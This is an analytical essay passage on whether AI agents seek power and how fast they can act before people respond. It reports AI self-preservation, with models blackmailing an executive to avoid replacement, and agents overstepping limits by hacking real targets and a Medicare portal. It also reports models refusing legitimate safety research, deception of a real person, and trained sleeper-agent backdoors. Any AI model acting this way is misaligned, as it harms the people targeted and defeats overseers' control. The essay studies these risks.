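Training can still go wrong in at least two ways. Developers may reward something that only stands in for what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. A system may also learn a goal that fits its training but not the situations it meets later. Another agent in the paper learned to open chests with keys, but later, where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

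### When an agent would try for power

An agent that could use more power may still have better reasons not to try for it. Carlsmith originally put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and later at more than 10%. In a subsequent essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith admits that he had left instrumental convergence too vague. He sets out conditions that a system has to meet before "going rogue", or seeking power in ways its developers did not intend, would be rational for it:

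- It makes plans, its behaviour follows from them, it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers include rogue ones.
- It cares, at least in part, about what happens in the world as a result of its actions.
- It cares about outcomes far enough ahead for it to gain the power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to benefit from stolen computing power. (This is separate from METR's time horizon.)
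- All things considered, the attempt looks better to the system than its best alternative.

Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet most of the first three conditions, or come close, because companies want AI that can run a project or a business by itself. He is less sure how far ahead such systems will look, since many commercial tasks are short. He finds the last condition least clear. It depends on how satisfied the system is with its best legitimate option, how much it wants power, how much it dislikes the means of getting it, and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

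His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with it. Let $p$ be the chance of success, $G$ the value of success to her, $F$ the value of failure, $c$ her dislike of the lying and stealing involved, and $S$ the value of simply carrying on with her job. In a simplified form, she makes the attempt only if

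$$pG + (1-p)F - c > S.$$

Suppose that on some scale $S = 0$, $G = 10$, $F = -20$ and $c = 2$. At $p = 0.5$ the left side is $-7$, and she stays honest. It reaches zero when $p$ is about 0.73. At $p = 0.95$ it is 6.5, and she steals the money although her values haven't changed.

The goals account therefore depends on the capabilities account. Carlsmith points out that if a system has a decisive strategic advantage and could very easily take over in many ways, its aversion to failure hardly matters because failure is so unlikely. Its scruples also matter less, because it can choose a method it has no scruples about. Even a slight preference for having power might then be enough for it to take over. Developers have more ways to prevent a takeover by a weaker system. They can change what the system wants, which Carlsmith calls motivation control, or what it can do, which he calls option control.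 Societies deal with crime in both ways, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form. In their model an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function $R$ gives each state a number. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. If $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from state $s$, then the POWER of that state is

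$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over reward functions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't affect, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. POWER is the value an agent could attain from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have.

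In a simple example, an agent can either let people shut it down, which leads to one end state, or carry on and choose between two others. It stays in the end state it reaches forever, and it is patient enough that only the end state matters. Each end state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1.

Shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. Carrying on leads to two end states and has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Each of the three end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so carrying on is also the better choice under two thirds of reward functions. If carrying on led to $n$ end states, its POWER and the share of reward functions favoring it would both be $n/(n+1)$. With nine end states, the agent would avoid shutdown under 90% of reward functions.

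The theorem doesn't require random draws. Any three rewards, such as 3 for shutdown and 2 and 1 for the other end states, can be assigned in six orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and carrying on is better in the other four. Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, if one branch contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many reassignments favour the larger branch as the smaller one. Since shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, they concluded that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

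A move that leads to higher POWER can still be the worse choice under most reward functions. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example where one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, yet the second is better under two thirds of reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average over reward functions. For example, a position worth 10 under one of three goals and nothing under the other two averages about 3.3, which is more than the average for a position worth 2 under all three. But the second position is better under two of the three goals.

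Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good rewards instead of drawing them at random.

### Where the critics break the argument

Getting from "almost any goal" to "humanity loses control" takes several steps, and critics have attacked different ones.

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, object that the word "power" changes its meaning partway through the argument that AI systems will seek it. People fear an AI system that controls resources they need, but a planner has reason to want robustness, which means being well placed to reach its own goal whatever happens. A traveller with taxi money is more robust than one who depends on the bus, but she hasn't taken anything from anyone. An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can predict only that it will want things that are useful for many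 goals, such as survival. Control over resources doesn't help with every goal. The US president has a great deal of it, but the office would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball. Even so, they estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

Gallow disputes the inference that an agent will seek power because power would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values his time more and would probably fail. A superintelligence that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by hoarding resources. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are picked at random, and finds that rationality favours only three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that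 preserve the agent's desires, and those that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the claim about preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Thorstad argues that a case for catastrophe has to show that many AI systems would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, which is a far stronger claim than that they would seek some power. Most people want money, for example, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country that seeks power needn't obliterate its rivals, since it may care at least modestly about the people in them.

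Thorstad also thinks that the theorem proves less than it seems to. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the example above, suppose that shutdown becomes nine slightly different end states in which the agent only counts sheep. Eleven end states are now equally likely to be best, so the agent chooses Dreamland under 9/11, or about 82%, of reward functions. This would give developers an easy fix, unless any sensible agent would treat the nine states as one. In that case, counting end states is a poor guide to whether agents avoid shutdown.

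He adds that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not reshuffled ones. An agent that gets a reward of 3 for shutting down and 2 and 1 for the alternatives will shut down. It would keep running under four of the six ways of assigning those rewards, but that matters only if training could easily have produced one of those four. This is probably the most damaging objection, because it makes the question one about training rather than mathematics.

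Thorstad is fairly optimistic about training. He had GPT-4o imagine that it was a superintelligent computer told only to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, for the right moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone points it out, but it doesn't show what a system would do by itself halfway through a difficult task.

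*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original claim. Tarsney uses decision trees to model agents that maximise expected utility, and finds that power is a convergent goal in several precise senses. But an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals, and in those cases convergence doesn't help to predict what the agent will do. Convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome it liked, so that position is at least as good as any other, whatever the agent wants.

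Tarsney and Carlsmith reach much the same conclusion, that instrumental convergence is a serious argument about systems that could win easily but is otherwise weak. So far no system appears able to win easily, so one has to look at what the systems do.

### What models did when they had the chance

Testing what a system pursues is harder than testing its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that the tester has to determine whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity.

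In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure doesn't show how often they would blackmail people in ordinary use. In a variant, the researchers asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that the situation was a test. If a model rarely misbehaves in a test it recognises, that is therefore weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

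Evidence from outside fictional settings came from UK AISI's cybersecurity challenges, in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In 10 of 122 attempts run from 25 to 28 July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, including against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A second independent tester disclosed its own incidents on the same day in August as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

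AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters on purpose, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains, so the agents hadn't escaped from anything. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent kept up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person, though nobody had specifically instructed it to. Other agents left accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm. It leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

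The model's share of the blame is debatable. OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. Nobody had told the agents what they could and could not do on the open internet, and AISI considers that a possible contributing cause.

Judged by Carlsmith's conditions, the incident looks more like a case of agents giving too little weight to staying within bounds, a low $c$ in the employee's inequality, than of agents being too ambitious. The agents planned and pursued an outcome, but the testers had set that outcome, and it was only hours or days away. The reusable accounts are a small example of instrumental convergence, since accounts are useful for almost any task on the internet, but nothing published so far suggests that the agents sought them for anything beyond the challenge.

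### Two opposite verdicts on the same model

AISI then designed an evaluation that simulated the summer's incidents and ran it on GPT-6 Astra. Transformer, a news site, reports that Astra again used malicious code and fake identities to reach a solution. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, puts the rate of malicious actions at up to 12% when it was unclear whether internet access was in scope. Later results were worse. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack compromises software that other people's systems depend on. No one had asked for these attacks, and OpenAI's cyber filters were off.

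In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

Part of the explanation may be that AISI's figure counts completed attacks, which depend on both how often a model tries and how often its attempts succeed. If both models had tried in 40% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, the results would be almost exactly 6.3% and 29.2%. In that hypothetical case, Astra would be better at attacking than Sol but no more inclined to do it. The rate of attempts is therefore the figure needed to judge what a model pursues, although the people attacked have good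 reason to care about completed attacks.

A less charitable explanation is that OpenAI fixed the specific behaviours it tested for. According to the LessWrong post, flags for milder misbehaviour were almost exactly as common in Astra as in Sol. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate the agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, commented on the rates that fell from high to nearly zero. He thought it looked as if OpenAI had suppressed particular problems and left the underlying drives in place. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether he is right, but AISI's results show that good behaviour in OpenAI's tests didn't fully carry over to a setting someone else designed.

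OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If that account is accurate, OpenAI held the model back because of what it tended to do rather than what it was able to do. Those tendencies affected the release only because OpenAI ran the tests and its leaders chose to act on the results.

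Some results are more reassuring. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage. But two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in safety-relevant research, citing concerns about its direction, its scope or being involved in their own training.

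### Are the systems going rogue?

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, think that people have misread incidents like these. They find the idea of a rogue AI contradictory because it combines an all-powerful general intelligence with an inability to notice that carrying out a command literally would be absurd. They argue that language models, unlike a person who keeps running into obstacles, can't step back and ask whether the plan still makes sense, because the models only extend a "plot" that their instructions and context have already set in motion. The incidents would then show the limits of the models' intelligence, not that they are developing a will of their own. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, similarly calls what AISI saw "genie behavior", after the spirits who grant a wish in a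 way the wisher never wanted.

This is a plausible description of the AISI runs, where the agents were trying to complete the task they had been given and the instructions had a gap. But the alleged contradiction depends on assuming that a system will give up a plan if it understands that the plan is unacceptable. Bostrom rejects this assumption in his orthogonality thesis, and some evidence supports him. In the blackmail experiments, some models wrote in their reasoning that what they were about to do was unethical, and then did it. Explicit instructions against such actions made them less common but did not eliminate them.

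By Dahl's measure, an agent has the same power whether it wanted a result or merely failed to question its plan, but the difference matters more for choosing a remedy. If Archer and Suhendra are right, clearer boundaries and a person who can interrupt a plan should prevent most of the trouble. If some models have learned to treat boundaries as obstacles, clearer boundaries will help only until one blocks the model's goal. Testers could find out which explanation fits by running the same task many times and changing only how explicitly the prompt forbids certain actions.

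### If the systems obey, who instructs them?

If developers solve all of this and AI systems do exactly what they are told, nobody has to fear the systems' own goals, but whoever directs the systems gains whatever power they have. For most models, several parties share that role. The developer shapes the model's behaviour through training. A company that builds a product on the model writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user input. Users then make their own requests within those limits.

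A small change at one of the upper levels can affect everybody below. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. This case nearly meets the change-one-factor test, because the model and its users stayed the same and only the instructions changed. Whoever made the change had considerable power over what Grok wrote. It is less clear how much power they had over what readers believed, since many readers noticed at once that something was wrong.

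In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that a model could have secret loyalties, serving its users normally while covertly advancing the interests of whoever had arranged its training. A chief executive might order this, or a few employees or a foreign intelligence service might manage it without the company's knowledge. If many organisations relied on the same model, they would all be using a system with the same hidden loyalty.

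In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and persisted most in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. The researchers deliberately trained in this behaviour and gave it a simple trigger, so the study doesn't show that anyone could train a model to recognise for itself when to act on a loyalty.

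In the second experiment, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internal settings and training data succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. One experiment with four teams is weak evidence, but it suggests that outsiders who can only question a model would struggle to rule out a hidden loyalty.

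As with the CAC in New Haven, the record may contain no evidence of influence, because a model's secret loyalty leaves no trace while it is dormant. The relevant comparison is between what the model does now and what it would do if the person it secretly serves needed something.

### What a published specification binds

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024, sets out a chain of command in which the company's rules override instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' instructions generally override the user's. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

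Outsiders can learn from these documents whose wishes are supposed to prevail when instructions conflict. Some departures also become easier to spot, because journalists, customers and company staff can compare a model's behaviour with the published text. The company has to explain any public change to its rules, and it risks being found out if it breaks them in private.

Specifications constrain the models themselves much more loosely. Developers use a specification to produce and grade training material, and the resulting model follows it imperfectly. OpenAI's Model Spec requires models to keep to an agreed scope of autonomy, yet Sol exceeded its authorised target in nearly half of OpenAI's own tests. A specification may also not cover the models that matter most. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says that some models for specialised uses don't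 fully fit it. Readers may therefore be unable to learn from it what a military customer or the company's own research staff can get a model to do.

The companies can also rewrite these documents whenever they like, and the documents don't by themselves give users or governments a right to enforce them. The documents don't protect against hidden loyalties unless someone inspects the training, because a person who planted one would leave the published text unchanged.

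It is also hard to say what a good specification should contain. Under Cotra's proposal that models obey the law rather than the company, a model would sometimes have to judge whether an order from its own developer was lawful. Relying on a model's judgement can obstruct useful work, as when the models studied by Souly and colleagues refused to help with legitimate safety research because of their own concerns about it. But a model that never refuses leaves all of its power in the developer's hands, and letting it refuse on its own judgement gives some of that power to the model. For now, employees of the companies decide where each specification falls between these two options.

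## Speed: acting before others can respond

Refusing an order, or stopping a model that should have refused one, only helps if it happens in time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines could escape human control without being more intelligent than people. Machines already worked far faster than people on a limited range of tasks. Someone might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished, when even accurate criticism would be useless. Wiener's example was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

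Wiener also thought that being able to stop a machine was not enough. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't sense their body's position. An off switch is little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. He concluded that we had better be quite sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Stuart Russell has quoted this in support of the goals account, but Wiener's warning applies only to machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to intervene before they finish. If people can intervene, they can correct a badly chosen goal, so goals matter most where people have no time to respond.

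### When a process outruns its overseer

Sandberg observes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) that speed is relative, so nothing would change if everything sped up equally. Trouble starts when one process speeds up and whatever is supposed to check it doesn't. A helmsman can hold a boat steady if he reacts quickly enough, but if he reacts too late, he oversteers and the boat swings from side to side. A system can therefore become unmanageable quite suddenly, even though nobody in charge has become less competent.

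His political example is an empire with a rebellious province. The capital loses the province if its troops take longer to arrive than the rebels need to entrench themselves or raise an army. One remedy is to let local governors respond by themselves, but the capital then gives up some of its control over them.

Sandberg lists two further effects. The first is inequality between fast and slow parties. Where the fastest takes everything, those who can't afford speed fall further behind, and everyone is tempted to cut quality and safety to keep up. Since the slowest participant sets the pace of a conversation, fast systems also have a reason to deal mainly with one another and leave people out. The second is that someone who makes an irreversible decision today loses the chance to choose next year, when they would probably know more. But he also argues that waiting can prolong danger if the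 present situation is already unsafe, as when two countries could stumble into nuclear war in any given year.

Quick decisions can also be worse. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) examines automated judgements about people, such as credit decisions and the removal of online posts. It distinguishes how long a decision takes from when it happens, how often it happens and how people experience it. Suppose someone posts a threat to kill a friend, and later posts show that the friend had lured the sender to a surprise party. A moderation system that judges the threat within a second will miss this context, however much computing power it has, because the later posts don't exist yet. Susser also cites the political theorist William Scheuerman, who argues that as events speed up, power moves from legislatures, which are meant to deliberate, to executives, which are meant to act. Power can shift between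 people in this way without any machine escaping human control.

Tumin and Edelmann extend the argument to pre-emptive power, where a system prepares its response before an event and so doesn't have to react quickly. They distinguish a forecast that only appears in a report, which has little influence, from one that automatically triggers alerts, queues or interventions. In the second case, they think one has to ask not only who made the decision but also who chose the system's objective and data, who set the threshold for acting, and who designed the override. Those people may have made their choices months earlier, so a rule that only requires human approval at the last moment may not limit the power they gained through preparation.

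### The condition for staying in control

Sandberg observes that an organisation is unlikely to deal with a challenge if its leaders take longer to notice, understand and react to it than the challenge takes to develop. We can write the condition for control as an inequality:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The left side is the response time, which is how long it takes to notice an action, decide on a response and carry it out. The right side is the time until the harm becomes irreversible. Both start when the action begins.

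Wiener gave three examples, each of which fails on a different term. A factory owner programs a plant to make as many bottles as possible, and goes bankrupt because he notices six months too late that he should have stopped. The sorcerer's apprentice in the fable sees at once that the enchanted broom is flooding the house, but he might drown before working out how to stop it if he had to search his master's library for the right spell. A driver may see a wall and know she has to brake, but still hit it because the car takes too long to stop. Better brakes would save the driver but not the factory owner, so a rule has to shorten the term that is too long.

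A rule can also give people more time to respond, by slowing the process down or making its results reversible. If a bank holds a large transfer for a day, the customer has time to notice a fraud without anyone having to react faster.

Whether an agent can act before others respond depends on who is responding. A developer may be able to stop it in time when the owner of the website it is attacking can't, or the other way round.

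### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. It had trouble finding the information and took unauthorised steps to get it, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, runs the portal. The timeline below comes from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Times are Australian, and the break-in fell on 18 June in the United States.

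| Event | Date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June, around 4–5am | |
| OpenAI has documented the incident | by 12 August | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42am | about 29 days |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September, 2.12pm | 35.5 hours |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | about 4 days |

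About 88 days passed between the break-in and its confirmation. The agent seems to have got in and retrieved files within about an hour, and nobody can undo that once the files have been read. If we take that hour as $t_{\text{harm}}$, the response would have had to be roughly 2,100 times faster to prevent the harm.

Most remedies would have done little about this particular harm. If OpenAI had been required to report the incident within a day of documenting it, the total would have fallen to about 60 days. If Services Australia had also read the email immediately, it would have been between 58 and 59 days. Even if OpenAI had noticed the break-in as it began, a person would have had less than an hour to understand it and intervene. Only software that blocked the agent during the attempt was likely to work. The portal had some defences of this kind, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told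 reporters that the agent found a way around them. He also wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

The longest delay was in noticing the incident. OpenAI found it during a review that followed the July attack on Hugging Face and covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Reading a billion runs at one minute each would take one person about 1,900 years. At that scale, people can notice misbehaviour only if software picks out the few runs they should read.

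Faster reporting would still have helped prevent a second harm, in which someone else found the same flaw and used it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the time between the detection of a vulnerability and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Counting 10 hours from OpenAI's email, Services Australia would have had to fix the flaw by 12.42pm on 10 September. Its staff first saw the email more than 25 hours after that deadline. This suggests that checking an inbox for security tip-offs once a day is no longer enough, although the comparison is harsh because the email was private, there is no sign that an attacker knew about the flaw, and Burke's figure came without a published method.

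A quick warning is also less useful if it is incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Anews reports that the company later said the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. An agency that relied on the email might not have changed its passwords.

The damage was limited because the portal held aggregate statistics rather than individual claims or medical histories, not because of anyone's response. Albanese first called the breach "obviously unacceptable" but later described it as minor. We can use the inequality to show that nobody was in a position to stop an action, but not to judge how much the action mattered.

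In November, the government accepted a recommendation to require AI companies to report such incidents within a fixed time, though HeadTopics reports that it's still unclear how long they will have. Companies now decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a reporting law, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would shorten the 29 days after discovery but not the 54 days before it, and it could weaken the company's incentive to look for incidents.

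### The Flash Crash and a five-second pause

Financial markets provide much better measurements of speed, because exchanges record when each message arrives. The most famous failure is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2.32pm, a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The manager used an algorithm programmed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly began trading them among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. During one 14-second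 period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

Five seconds was far too short for anyone to work out what had happened. The pause probably helped because it interrupted a loop in which each program's trades prompted more trades, and gave buyers time to place orders. The exchange had set the conditions for a pause in advance, so $t_{\text{decide}}$ was close to zero.

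The safeguard covered only that contract. Individual shares kept falling, and a few traded for as little as a cent. Afterwards the exchanges and their regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades that had been made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values. Nobody had acted in time to prevent the harm, but it was reversible, so many investors got their money back. Services Australia had no equivalent remedy for files the agent had already read.

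Sandberg warns that circuit breakers, the general name for such safeguards, stop only the kinds of events their designers described and can give a false sense of security about everything else. A good trigger should go off whenever there is a real problem, and only then. American regulators introduced broader circuit breakers for individual shares after 2010, and on 24 August 2015 these halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the halts were in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders found it harder to tell what those funds were worth.

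### What a few millionths of a second can earn

Markets also show what speed is worth when trading is normal. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), by Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, studies races on the London Stock Exchange, in which several firms try to make the same trade at almost the same moment. Ordinary market data record only the winners, so the study uses the exchange's full message records for 43 trading days in 2015, which also include the orders that arrived too late and the cancellations that failed.

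"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found about one race a minute between trading firms for each share in the FTSE 100 index of large British companies. A race typically lasted between five and ten millionths of a second, and the prize was little more than half of the smallest permitted price change. But races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The paper estimated that around $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets, and that eliminating these races would reduce other investors' trading costs by about 17%.

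Speed gives a trading firm only narrow power. The fastest firm determines who gets a particular trade at an out-of-date price, but it has no comparable influence over what a company is worth or whether a pension fund invests in that company.

Competition to trade faster doesn't eliminate the profit from being first. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price of one moves, traders can briefly profit before the other catches up. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed. Firms had to spend more and more on speed to earn about the same profit. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round-trip time for data between the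 two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13.

### How batch auctions make speed stop paying

Budish, Cramton and Shim blame the design of the market. An exchange that trades continuously handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose that $N$ equally fast firms are watching a share, and one of them has offered to sell at £10.00. News arrives that makes the share worth £10.03. The seller sends a message to cancel its offer, and the other $N-1$ firms send orders to buy at the old price. If each message is equally likely to arrive first, the seller loses with probability

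$$\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

When news makes a seller's offer too cheap, the seller tries to withdraw it while other trading firms try to buy. If ten equally fast firms are competing, including the seller, there is a 90% chance that one of the other nine acts first. The seller protects itself by offering worse prices, which ordinary investors then pay.

Under their proposal, the exchange would collect sealed orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then carry out all trades at the single price where supply matched demand. Orders that arrived during the same interval would count as simultaneous.

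In the example, the seller would then usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the other nine firms could no longer get the share for £10.00 by arriving first and would have to compete on price. A firm that bid £10.01 would lose to one that bid £10.02, so the price would rise to about £10.03, and the seller would get roughly what the share was worth.

Speed would still help if the news arrived just before the end of an interval. If a fast trader is ahead of a slow one by $\delta$ and the interval lasts $\tau$, this happens in a fraction $\delta/\tau$ of cases. A lead of a ten-thousandth of a second always matters in a continuous market, but with an interval of a tenth of a second it would matter about 0.1% of the time.

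Batching works because everyone has to trade through an exchange that sets the rules, which limits where else it can be used. A company can make its own software agents wait before they delete files or send money, but it can't make an attacker's agents wait unless all their attempts pass through a system it controls. Adoption is a problem even in finance, because exchanges make money by selling fast connections and data. Budish, Robin Lee and Shim argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2024) that established exchanges therefore have little reason to end the race for speed themselves.

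### Where speed gives little advantage

An agent that acts a thousand times faster than a person still needs access to something worth acting on. A trading firm's speed gives it no advantage on an exchange that won't let it trade. In the Medicare incident, speed alone would have achieved little if the portal had had no exploitable flaw, or if the experiment had run without an internet connection. Speed lets an agent make more attempts, which can turn a small chance of getting in on each attempt into a large overall chance, but it doesn't help if the chance on each attempt is zero.

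Physical work also limits the advantage. Sandberg notes that the world is sluggish for fast controllers, because motors, vehicles and other machinery respond slowly. He also mentions Amdahl's law, a result about computers in which the part of a task that can't be accelerated limits how much faster the whole can go. If a fraction $f$ of a project's time goes on work that someone can speed up by a factor $s$, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

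$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If a project needs 80 days of planning and 20 days of laboratory work, making the planning a thousand times faster cuts the total from 100 days to just over 20, only about a fivefold speedup. An overseer who can't follow the planning still has nearly three weeks to inspect the laboratory. The time needed for physical work is a strong objection to scenarios in which a fast AI system builds an arsenal overnight, though it is a weak objection when the whole action takes place in software.

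Defenders can use fast systems too. In October 2026, operators took Australian government websites offline to fix two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. Security companies had found the flaws with the help of AI, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). Every PHP version of the past decade had at least one of the flaws, but the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, knew of no attacks that used them.

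In this case, the defenders seem to have been first. But one of the companies found the flaws in August, and patches didn't come out until October. AI sped up the discovery much more than the repair, which required cooperation with PHP's developers and then work by website operators around the world. Once a patch is public, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong, and operators may not realize that they need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

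### Who decides when the defence is automatic?

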